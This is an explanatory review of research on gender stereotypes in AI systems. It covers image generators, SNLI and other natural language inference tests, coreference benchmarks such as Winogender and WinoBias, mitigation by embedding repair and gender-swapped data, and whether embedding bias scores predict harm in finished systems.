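The scores for individual generators are rough, because a single image changes a category's score by four percentage points. But Gen-4 showed men in 96% of the images for male professions and 4% of those for female ones, while Nova Canvas showed them in 64% and 38%, and a few images can't explain a gap that large. Another limitation is that Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool and used language models to collect the labour figures.

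Across all the generators, men appeared in 93.0% of the images for male professions but made up 81.1% of the US workforce in those jobs. For female professions, men appeared in 22.5% of the images and made up 17.0% of the workforce. Contreras says the images for female professions had fewer men than the workforce, but by these averages they had slightly more. The generators therefore exaggerated the male majority in male professions and, if anything, understated the female majority in female ones.

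Gen-4 would also look balanced if all its images were counted together, because men appeared in 46.7% of them, but it had the strongest stereotypes by profession. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored 0.60% against US data, almost a perfect match with the workforce, and −2.00% against global data. But it showed men in 88% of the images for male professions and 24% of those for female ones, both higher than in the US workforce. It scored close to zero against US data because it exaggerated the stereotype in male professions and reduced it in female ones, and the two errors almost exactly cancelled out in the average.

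## What stereotypes are in natural language inference data, and do models act on them?

SNLI, the Stanford collection of sentence pairs, contains gender stereotypes that crowd workers introduced when they wrote its hypotheses. Models trained on it often infer a person's gender from an occupation. It is less clear how much of this behaviour comes from SNLI, because the models' word vectors already contain associations from the much larger collections of text used to build them.

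### How workers wrote the sentences

Nearly all the captions in SNLI come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 descriptions of 30,000 photographs. Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 workers the captions without the photographs. Using only a caption and general knowledge, each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

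Hiding the photographs was meant to ensure that the text alone determined the correct label, but it also meant that workers had to invent details about people they couldn't see. One caption reads "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella." For the sentence that might be true, the worker described her as happy and wearing a fairy costume. Of the four other workers who labelled this pair, two chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

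Rudinger and colleagues use the term elicitation bias for stereotypes that workers introduce when they write sentences based on a caption. They distinguish it from caption bias, which was already in the Flickr30k captions because of which photographs were chosen or how people described them. In one of their examples, the caption mentions an adult with red boots and a purse walking down a street, and the worker's "might be true" sentence describes a prostitute looking for clients. The caption doesn't suggest this, so the stereotype must have come from the worker.

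### Words associated with women and men

To look for such patterns in the whole collection, Rudinger and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the premises was associated with each word in the hypotheses. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂))]

Here w₁ is a word in a premise, w₂ is a word in its hypothesis, and P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that they occur together. PMI is 0 if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often than that. Suppose "women" makes up 2 of every 1,000 words in the premises, but 40 of every 1,000 in the premises whose hypotheses contain "gossip". The ratio is then 20 and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.

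These are some of the words with the highest PMI for each label. An asterisk marks an association that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of words tested.

| Label | Premise mentions "women" | Premise mentions "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | scarves*, smile*, affection, chat | workers*, computers*, cowboys*, guitars |
| Neutral | gossip*, husbands*, actresses*, bridesmaids* | engineers*, thieves*, supervisors, contractors |
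| Contradiction | bikinis*, dresses*, politics, towels | motel*, gossip, sailors, helmets |

"Hairdresser" had the highest PMI with "woman" across all three labels combined. Rudinger and colleagues see stereotypes of women as talkative, concerned with appearance and defined by their relationships with men, and of men as manual workers or technical professionals. They found similar patterns for children, such as "pigtails" for "girl" and "misbehaving" for "boy".

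The evidence is weaker for "supervisors", which did not pass the significance test, than for "hairdresser", "gossip" and "engineers", which did. PMI also tends to be higher for rare words, because a word that occurs only a few times can easily occur mostly with women. This is why the misspelling "wemon" is on the list for "women", even though the researchers excluded combinations that occurred fewer than five times. Because space was limited, they printed only a selection of lists that showed harmful stereotypes, so the lists can't be used to estimate how common stereotypes are in SNLI.

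PMI doesn't fully separate what the workers contributed from what the captions contributed either. If a caption describes a woman cutting someone's hair, a worker who calls her a hairdresser is drawing a reasonable conclusion. The association between "woman" and "hairdresser" could then come partly from the choice of photographs. Rudinger and colleagues accept that the two kinds of bias may not be as separate as their names suggest.

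The researchers thought the stereotypes were strongest in the neutral hypotheses, and they suggest this is because "might be true" is the least restrictive of the three instructions. A true caption has to follow from the original and a false one has to conflict with it, but a possible one only has to be plausible, and stereotypes are an easy source of plausible details. This is a hypothesis based on reading the lists, since the study didn't measure the strength of stereotyping for each label.

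A stereotype in a neutral hypothesis may also do less harm than one elsewhere. If a premise mentions women and the hypothesis says they are gossiping, a model trained on the label "neutral" correctly learns that the gossip doesn't follow. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a model might treat neutral statements as equally likely to be true or false. That would be unfair to a group that workers often wrote negative things about.

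A more direct source of error would be entailment pairs in which the premise mentions a nurse and the hypothesis calls the nurse a woman. Rudinger and colleagues didn't look for these, because they started with gender words in the premise and searched for associated words in the hypothesis. They also analysed only the data, so that their findings wouldn't depend on any particular model, which left open what a model would learn from it.

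### What models learn from the workers' habits

Models can learn some side effects of the way workers wrote SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on whether a hypothesis follows from or contradicts its premise, so a network without the premise should do little better than guess. The network was right 69% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would be right 34% of the time.

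It could do this because certain words hint at the label. For example, workers who needed a false caption often wrote that somebody was asleep. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that 84% of uses of "sleeping" in their portion of SNLI were in contradictions, and 94% of uses of "vacation" were in neutral hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the network's improvement over guessing was largest for SNLI. It was also large for MultiNLI (MNLI), where workers wrote hypotheses for a wider range of texts, including fiction and telephone conversations. On three of the five datasets in which people only judged existing sentences, the network did no better than guessing. But it also did well on one dataset that a program had converted from another task, so such clues don't come only from people writing hypotheses. The results show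 that networks learn the workers' habits, but not that the networks learn gender stereotypes in particular.

### The same instructions for language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write training data, so Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI crowd workers' instructions to three 2023 models: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI premises. The researchers also tried PaLM 2 but left it out of the main analysis because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample, compared with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

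Labels were easier to predict from the models' hypotheses alone than from the workers'. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time on those written by models, compared with 72% on those written by people. The models also repeated phrases often. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually in false statements about people who were doing something else.

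The gender stereotypes were similar to those in SNLI. These are some of the words with the highest PMI when both words were in the same hypothesis:

| Writer | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | makeup, knitting, cakes, yoga | wrestling, suits, poker, tractor |
| GPT-4 | oven, baking, bikini, shopping | mowing, suits, football, skyscraper |
| Llama 2 | makeup, nails, knitting, tea | golf, basketball, football, guitar |
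| Mistral 7B | baby, sewing, groceries, shopping | boxing, fighting, suits, horse |

Some associations went against the usual stereotypes. In entailed hypotheses, Llama 2 and Mistral associated "woman" with "scientist", although the association wasn't statistically significant. When the premise mentioned women, GPT-4's contradictions (false captions) tended to include "suits", "meeting" and "business". Proebsting and Poliak suggest that this may also reflect a gender bias, presumably because the model is still using the stereotype when it chooses a business meeting as the opposite of what women are doing.

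"Hairdresser" and "gossip" are missing from the new lists for SNLI because Proebsting and Poliak used fewer premises and counted words differently. Which words appear evidently depends on the method, but in both studies the general themes are appearance and domestic life for women, and work and sport for men.

The similarity doesn't show that the instructions caused the stereotypes. The models had learned from text that people wrote, so they may have produced the same stereotypes under any instructions. They didn't simply copy SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the workers' hypotheses for the same captions. Proebsting and Poliak used only one version of the prompt, and asking for varied or unstereotyped sentences might have changed the results.

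### Two million pairs that should be neutral

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether trained models infer gender from occupations. They built their test from a simple template:

The [person] [verb] a/an [object].

Each premise names an occupation, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with a gendered word in place of the occupation. The researchers combined 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", to make more than two million sentence pairs. They excluded occupations that specify gender, such as "nun" and "salesman", so the correct label is always neutral.

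For the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", a model that used GloVe word vectors gave these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet. | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet. | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

The model treated the driver as a man. Changing one word of the hypothesis switched the model's most likely answer from entailment to contradiction, although a driver can be a man or a woman.

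To summarize the results, Dev and colleagues averaged the probability of the neutral label over all M pairs:

net neutral = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M) / M

where n₁ is the probability of "neutral" for the first pair, and so on. A perfect model would score 1. The researchers trained three models on SNLI, using vectors from GloVe, from BERT and from ELMo, which like BERT adjusts a word's vector to its sentence. The scores were 0.387 for GloVe, 0.417 for ELMo and 0.421 for BERT. In each case, neutral was the most likely label for only about 39% of the pairs.

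The GloVe model wrongly gave a 98% probability that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady, and a 98% probability that a mechanic who can afford a pig is not. These are the most extreme results out of two million. The average score also doesn't measure the direction of the errors, so a model that labelled every pair "contradiction" would score 0 even if it had learned nothing about gender.

### Ordinary errors or stereotypes?

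A low score could mean that a model is bad at recognising neutral pairs in general. Dev and colleagues argue against this explanation in two ways. The first is that the models labelled almost 90% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, so ordinary errors couldn't explain their low scores on the new pairs. This argument is weak because the SNLI test pairs resemble the training data, unlike new sentences such as those about mechanics who can afford pigs.

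The same paper's nationality test is a better comparison because it used the same verbs and similar objects, in pairs such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car". The GloVe model's average neutral score on these pairs was 0.713, so strange sentences alone don't reduce the score to 0.387. But the two tests change different kinds of words, and Dev and colleagues caution that they aren't strictly comparable.

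Their second argument relies on an experiment. They removed the direction from "he" to "she" from all the GloVe vectors, much as in the repairs of embeddings, and trained the model again. If the errors had nothing to do with gender, this should have had no more effect than removing a random direction. They therefore also tried eight random directions and averaged the results:

| GloVe model | Original | "He"–"she" removed | Random direction removed |
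|---|---|---|---|
| Average neutral probability | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| Neutral is the most likely label | 39% | 52% | 41% |
| Neutral probability above 0.5 | 32% | 47% | 32% |
| Neutral probability above 0.7 | 11% | 30% | 12% |

Removing the gender direction raised the four scores by about 25% to 160%, while removing random directions changed them by at most 6%. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at 87%. This is good evidence that gender information in the vectors causes some of the errors.

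The 160% increase in the last row looks large because the score started at only 11%. The average neutral probability rose by 0.093, which is about 15% of the distance from 0.387 to a perfect score. After the removal, the model still gave more than half of the probability to wrong labels. These errors could come from gender information that the removal missed, from stereotypes in SNLI or from a general weakness with neutral pairs.

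The 2016 repair left the gender direction in words such as "man" and "woman", but Dev and colleagues removed it from every word. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making "man" and "woman" harder to distinguish rather than from making occupations more neutral.

The results for the other two systems, ELMo and BERT, were mixed. Removing the gender direction from all three layers of ELMo had no more effect than removing a random direction. Removing the gender direction from only the first layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, raised the average from 0.417 to 0.488. For BERT, removing it during both training and testing raised the average from 0.421 to 0.516. The paper describes the effect of removing random directions from BERT as negligible, but in its table this lowered the average to 0.338. If removing an irrelevant direction can change the score by that much, the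 improvement for BERT is weaker evidence than the improvement for GloVe.

### How much the wording matters

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made small changes to the same test that should not affect gender. In one version they negated the verb in both sentences, as in "The doctor did not buy a bagel." In another they added a clause such as "who came in the afternoon". The correct label was still neutral for every pair. The table shows how often five models chose it:

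| Model | Original | Added clause | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51% | 61% | 63% |
| ALBERT | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| ELMo | 42% | 40% | 13% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on WANLI | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI | 15% | 30% | 20% |

When the researchers added "not", ELMo's share of correct (neutral) answers fell by more than two thirds, and it went from clearly better than RoBERTa-base to worse. Selvam and colleagues describe this as a reduction in measured bias, but by their own definition a lower share of neutral answers means more bias. Either way, a model's gender bias about doctors shouldn't depend on whether the doctor in the sentence buys a bagel, so the test must be measuring other weaknesses too, which makes it a poor way to rank models. The ranking could also change if the researchers used a random tenth of the occupations.

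The template probably contributes to some of the errors, because the two sentences in each pair differ by only one word and models tend to treat high word overlap as a sign of entailment. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, found this tendency even in GPT-5.1. On ordinary pairs with high overlap, a third of which were neutral, it chose "neutral" only 21% of the time.

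### Comparing matching and mismatched pairs

If a model has learned a stereotype, rather than just being bad at the task, its errors should differ by gender. For example, it might predict entailment for "nurse" and "woman" but contradiction for "nurse" and "man".

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, divided their test pairs into three sets. In pro-stereotypical pairs, the gendered word matches the stereotype of the occupation, as with "nurse" and "woman". In anti-stereotypical pairs, it goes against the stereotype. The third set contains occupations without a clear stereotype, such as "accountant". The researchers classified 271 occupations using the crowd ratings from the 2016 study of analogies, and took their sentences from real image captions instead of a template.

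They tested five English models trained on SNLI. One of the Chinese models they tested, which had learned from a Chinese dataset, makes a useful comparison:

| Model | Matching pairs: entailment / contradiction | Mismatched pairs: entailment / contradiction | No stereotype: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 84% / 8% | 6% / 64% | 30% |
| BERT-base | 82% / 2% | 4% / 50% | 46% |
| BERT-large | 64% / 4% | 1% / 75% | 44% |
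| RoBERTa-base | 48% / 2% | 3% / 58% | 67% |
| RoBERTa-large | 91% / 0% | 5% / 43% | 46% |
| Chinese RoBERTa-large | 1% / 94% | 0% / 97% | 8% |

BERT-base chose entailment for 82% of the matching pairs and 4% of the mismatched ones, although the correct answer was neutral for both. This difference is the clearest evidence that the English models relied on stereotypes, because it is too large to be explained by a general weakness with neutral pairs. The Chinese model made even more errors, but it chose contradiction for almost everything, so we can't learn much about gender from its errors. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned enough about gendered words, which were less common in its training data than in SNLI.

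The table is more informative than the single score that the paper calculates from it:

s = [e_p + c_a + (1 − n_n)] / 3

Here e_p is the share of entailment answers for matching pairs, c_a is the share of contradiction answers for mismatched pairs, and n_n is the share of neutral answers for occupations without a stereotype. The first two terms include only errors that fit a stereotype, but the third includes every error, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 0.667. The Chinese model scored 0.634, slightly higher than BERT-base's 0.621, even though only BERT-base clearly distinguished matching from mismatched pairs.

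Anantaprayoon and colleagues checked their score by training models on deliberately wrong labels. They varied the share of wrong labels that fit the stereotypes from 0% to 100%, and the rest went against them. For English, their score had a correlation of 0.999 with this percentage, compared with −0.263 for a score based only on neutral answers. The test's design favours their score because the total number of wrong labels stayed the same, which left almost no change for a score that counts only neutral answers to detect. The researchers acknowledge that such an artificial setting could produce nearly perfect correlations. The test confirms that their score responds to the direction of errors, but not that it can compare models whose overall error rates differ.

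Real captions can also contain clues to gender that remain after a word is replaced. If a caption describes a man with a white beard and the researchers replace "man" with "nurse", the beard still suggests that the nurse is a man. They tried to filter out such sentences but could not remove them all.

### Statements about women and men in general

The stereotypes are less one-sided when the hypothesis makes a claim about women or men as a group. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested hypotheses such as "Women are less talented for jobs in software engineering." The premises came from real texts and never supported the generalization, so the correct label was again neutral.

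Four models were right about 95% of the time on an earlier version of this test. The researchers then used BERT to suggest new words for the hypotheses, and average accuracy fell to 57.5%. Much of this fall was deliberate, because they kept only sentences that at least one of three models had mislabelled. But ALBERT, which they had not used to select the sentences, was right only 69% of the time.

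Baldini and colleagues also separated errors that supported a stereotype from errors that went against it:

| Model | Errors supporting gender stereotypes | Errors against them |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| ELECTRA | 31.0% | 24.7% |
| RoBERTa | 15.7% | 17.2% |

ELECTRA made noticeably more errors in the stereotypical direction, but RoBERTa made slightly more in the opposite direction. When a model gives the same wrong answer for both groups, the authors attribute the error to brittleness rather than bias. For example, one model labelled a sentence about clean and stable households a contradiction for both white and Black people. Most of the gender sentences were about breadwinners, homemakers and programmers, so a model can evidently infer that a nurse is a woman without consistently accepting explicit claims about what women are good at.

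### Do models assume that workers are men?

Some apparent stereotyping may come from a general preference for one gender. If most occupations in a test are stereotypically male, a model that assumes everyone is a man will usually agree with the stereotype. The figures from Anantaprayoon and colleagues combine stereotypically male and female occupations, so they can't rule this out.

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, reported the two groups separately. They paired each short premise about one of 38 occupations with two hypotheses, such as "This text talks about a female occupation" and the same sentence with "male". They ignored the neutral label and compared only entailment with contradiction. The next table shows how often each model gave a higher entailment probability to the hypothesis naming the gender that dominates the occupation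 in the United States. All the models received the same test sentences, which came from datasets they had not been trained on.

| Model and training data | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Average gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 96% | 33% | 42 points |
| BERT, MNLI | 93% | 41% | 31 points |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 79% | 68% | 27 points |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 94% | 30% | 25 points |
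| BART, SNLI | 86% | 52% | 34 points |
| BART, MNLI | 88% | 38% | 21 points |

The last column gives the average difference between the entailment probabilities for "male" and "female", regardless of direction. In four of the six cases, the model gave "male" the higher probability for most sentences about female-dominated jobs. A general tendency to favor "male" explains a good deal of the apparent stereotyping in these models, as a general tendency to favor "man" did in the COCO image model. It can't explain all of it, because every model favored "male" more often for male-dominated jobs than for female-dominated ones. RoBERTa trained on SNLI mostly followed the stereotype for both groups.

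The test has two weaknesses. It ignores the neutral label, which is the correct answer if the question is whether the text establishes someone's gender. Also, "a female occupation" describes the job, not the person, so a model that accepts it for nursing may only reflect the fact that most nurses are women. The test is therefore better evidence that a model associates occupations with genders than that it makes unjustified inferences about individuals.

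All three types of model had a larger gap when trained on SNLI than on MNLI, although the initial models and test sentences were the same. The training pairs must therefore affect the bias. Sharma and colleagues also added gender-swapped copies of sentences about occupations to the training data, which reduced the bias in some cases.

None of this isolates the effect of the stereotypes that Rudinger and colleagues found. Workers wrote the hypotheses for both SNLI and MNLI, and the two collections have different kinds of premises, since SNLI's are captions that mostly describe people. A direct test would be to remove the stereotyped hypotheses from SNLI, retrain the model and compare the results, as Brunet and colleagues did with newspaper articles and word embeddings. Dev and colleagues showed that some of the bias comes from the word vectors, but could not determine how much of the rest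 comes from SNLI.

### Current language models

Newer models still make gendered inferences. Sun and colleagues tested the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on pairs with an occupation in the premise and a male word in the hypothesis:

| Occupation in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Mostly female | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

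The study lists the correct answers as evenly divided among the three labels. If so, GPT-5.1 labelled at most about a fifth of the neutral pairs correctly. If all the pairs were neutral, as in the 2023 study whose method Sun and colleagues followed, it mislabelled about 94% of them. The difference of 23 percentage points between the two kinds of occupation suggests that GPT-5.1 relied on a stereotype and didn't just assume that everyone was a man. The difference was much larger for BERT-base, but the two tests may have used different mixes of correct labels, so this doesn't establish that models have improved.

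Sun and colleagues also built a harder test that combined a male word and a mostly male occupation with up to four other features that encourage "entailment", such as a large overlap between premise and hypothesis and words like "might". In a typical neutral pair, the premise describes what Alex, a constable, did, and the hypothesis is that "he" might have done it. The pair is neutral because Alex could be a woman. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

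| Model | Three features | Three, with extended reasoning | Five features | Five, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Reasoning at length before answering helped GPT-5.1 considerably with three features but made little difference with five others. These scores don't measure gender bias alone, because the other features push towards the same answer. The neutral label is also debatable here, because many readers would take the word "he" as information that Alex is a man and accept the hypothesis.

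Sun and colleagues tested only male words, which is a limitation because some newer models favour women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers without specifying their gender. After the final stage of training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times as high as before the first stage of fine-tuning. The share of women was higher than in the US workforce, except in the most male-dominated occupations. But stereotypes about particular occupations persisted, so a model can write about women more often overall and still associate some jobs with men.

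Gadhia and colleagues used an NLI classifier to label the gender of people mentioned in OLMo's fine-tuning data, so that they could find out how the data portrayed each occupation. If a classifier infers gender from occupations, as BERT and RoBERTa did, it will label a nurse of unspecified gender as a woman, and the researchers will count the classifier's stereotype as a fact about the data.

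## Do stereotyped associations change what systems decide?

Stereotyped associations can change what a system decides. The clearest evidence comes from coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. But the strength of an association is generally a poor predictor of a system's decisions. In recent hiring tests, most language models slightly favoured women, even though the usual stereotype is that managers and engineers are men.

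### One pronoun and two people

Two teams independently published tests of gender bias in coreference resolution in 2018. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, and a paper with the same main title (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias. Both papers cite the earlier studies of word embeddings and image labels as evidence that models learn stereotypes. Many neural coreference systems take word embeddings as input, so they could inherit the embeddings' associations.

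Rudinger and colleagues begin with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son arrives at the hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many people fail to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A widely used program from Stanford similarly failed to link a female pronoun to "the surgeon", although it linked male and neutral ones.

Winogender is a controlled test based on the riddle. One item begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she" and ends with either "knew it was too late" or "was already dead". "She" is the paramedic in the first version and the passenger in the second. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" changes neither answer. The test has 60 occupations, two sentences for each, two ways of naming the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns, which makes 720 sentences.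 Ten crowd workers judged each sentence, and the majority gave the intended answer for all but two.

The researchers tested one system based on hand-written rules, one statistical system and one neural network:

| System | Answer changed between male and female pronoun | Male pronoun linked to the occupation | Female pronoun | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
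| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The neural system looks the least biased, at 13%, partly because it was bad at the task. It usually chose the occupation regardless of the sentence, and a system that always did so would score a perfect 0% in the first column while being wrong half the time. The neural system's accuracy was between 37% and 51%, depending on the type of sentence.

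The errors also followed stereotypes. All three systems did worse on sentences where the correct answer goes against the occupation's majority gender, for example when "he" refers to a librarian. With female pronouns, the rule-based system's accuracy fell from 38% to 10% and the neural system's from 51% to 37%.

### How "manager" became entirely male

In the US labour statistics that Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5% of managers were women. The three systems they tested had access to a list of how often nouns appear as male or female in a large collection of web news, where only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" were female. None of the systems predicted that a manager was female.

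The two drops have different causes. The first comes either from the news text or from mistakes by the program that compiled the list by automatically matching nouns with pronouns. The second occurs because a coreference system has to pick one person for each pronoun. If "manager" is nearly always male in its data, the other person in the sentence will always look like the better match for "she". Image models exaggerate the share of women among cooks in a similar way when a photograph is unclear.

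However, "none" is based on very few cases. Winogender has only four sentences that combine "manager" with a female pronoun, and the manager is the correct answer in two of them. The figure illustrates how an imbalance can grow from one step to the next, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for managers.

WinoBias provides better evidence that the noun list affected the answers. When Zhao and colleagues equalized the male and female counts for every noun in the list and retrained a statistical system, its gender gap on the harder WinoBias sentences fell from 9.1 to 0.2 points.

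### WinoBias and gender-swapped training text

Each WinoBias sentence contains two occupations, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician. The sentence is pro-stereotypical with "he" and anti-stereotypical with "she". Resolving the pronoun requires knowledge about physicians and clients, because the grammar allows either occupation. Other sentences are easier because the grammar allows only one. If a mechanic called a hairdresser and thanked her, "her" must be the hairdresser, because referring to the mechanic would require "herself".

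The test has 3,160 sentences and covers 40 occupations. The researchers scored systems out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct. The average score was 21.1 points higher for pro-stereotypical cases than for anti-stereotypical ones, across three systems and both kinds of sentence.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the causes in the training data. In OntoNotes, the standard collection of labelled text for this task, more than 80% of the people or other entities mentioned with "he" or "she" were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. To balance the data, they added a copy of the text in which a program had swapped the genders, turning "she" into "he" and "mother" into "father". They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", because "John went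 to his house" would otherwise become "John went to her house", where "her" no longer seems to refer to John.

The neural system gave these results on the harder sentences:

| Training, with names masked | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 73.5 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 66.4 |
| Repaired embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 66.5 |
| Gender-swapped text | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
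| Both | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 |

(The paper gives the first gap as 21.3, although the two scores differ by 22.3.)

The 2016 method had removed the gender direction from the repaired embeddings. Using them closed more than half of the gap, which is good evidence that associations in the embeddings had been influencing the system's answers. Adding the swapped text closed almost all of the rest. On a separate test set, used only once, the two changes together reduced the gap from 27.2 points for the original system to 2.1.

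The system's average score on these sentences rose only from 62.6 to 63.4, though, because it lost nearly as much on the pro-stereotypical cases as it gained on the others. Many of its earlier correct answers had evidently depended on the stereotype.

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested the same two remedies on the same neural system but measured bias differently. They compared how strongly the system linked "doctor" with "he" and with "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late." Repaired embeddings reduced the average difference by 32%, gender-swapped text by 66%, and both together by 83%. Accuracy barely changed. Two separate teams therefore found that both remedies reduced bias and that swapping the text reduced it more. This system kept its embeddings fixed during training. In models that adjusted their embeddings,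 Lu and colleagues found that repairing them significantly reduced accuracy.

### Ordinary text with the genders reversed

WinoBias was designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often stereotypes determine a system's answers in normal use. Zhao and colleagues therefore also swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents and retested the same neural system, without the two remedies. Its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and the statistical system's fell from 61.3 to 60.3. They conclude that systems often ignore gender if the text contains enough other clues.

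That is plausible, since a news article usually mentions a person several times and gives more context than a single sentence. But the score covers every link in a document, including links between companies, places and people whose gender is irrelevant. Sentences with a pronoun and two possible occupations are probably a small share of the total, so the system could do much worse on those sentences and still lose only half a point overall. Still, the result shows that a 21-point gap on WinoBias would be a bad estimate of the harm to ordinary documents.

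### Do embedding scores predict bias elsewhere?

Many researchers have judged whether an embedding is safe to use by scores such as WEAT, which measures how close two sets of words lie to two others. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a lower score means less bias in the finished system.

They trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT score, used it in a complete system and measured how much better the system worked for one group than for another. They then repeated the measurements after weakening the stereotypes in the embedding or deliberately strengthening them, which gave a wide range of scores. One way they altered the embedding was to remove sentences from the training text, such as those about female housekeepers to weaken a stereotype or male housekeepers to strengthen it. The other was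 to move the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart after training.

The study covered hundreds of models, two languages and two kinds of embedding: word2vec, and fastText, which also learns vectors for parts of words. These were the correlations for gender between WEAT and the bias of the finished system:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference (WinoBias) | moderate, positive | none |
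| English hate speech detection | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech detection | none positive | moderate, negative for precision |

In hate speech detection, the two ways of altering the embedding sometimes gave opposite results. Moving the vectors produced a moderate positive correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system found), while removing sentences produced a moderate negative one. Results also differed between unaltered embeddings trained on the same tweets. With fastText, the system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

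These results are compatible with those from WinoBias. Zhao and colleagues showed that changing an embedding can reduce bias in one task, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues showed that WEAT, a popular score for bias in embeddings, doesn't reliably predict how much bias a system will have. The only clear positive correlation was for word2vec on WinoBias, using the same coreference system as Zhao's team. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the best match there, because WEAT and WinoBias both concern careers. The distance between "she" and "salary" is of little use for detecting hate speech.

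The one real disagreement is over whether the 2016 repair makes finished systems less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided it because it leaves stereotyped words clustered together, so they expected it to lower WEAT without reducing bias in the finished system. Yet it cut the WinoBias gap from 21.3 to 7.9, probably because a coreference system compares a pronoun directly with an occupation, and the repair makes neutral occupations equally close to "he" and "she". The remaining clustering, such as "nurse" being near "receptionist", matters less for that comparison.

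### Who is harmed, and how?

A correlation with a system's errors still doesn't establish that anyone suffers from them. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that most of them were vague on this point. They distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. A representational harm is an unfavourable or demeaning portrayal of a group, which includes stereotyping. They then compared the harms that papers gave as their motivation with the harms that their techniques addressed:

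| Harm | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational | 52 | 43 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by citing harms they hadn't measured, often in programs that filter CVs. In 2016, for example, Bolukbasi's team warned that sexist embeddings could introduce "biases of various types into real-world systems". The criticism is slightly unfair to that study, because its search engine example does say who would be harmed and how, but the example was hypothetical, so the study still hadn't measured the harm.

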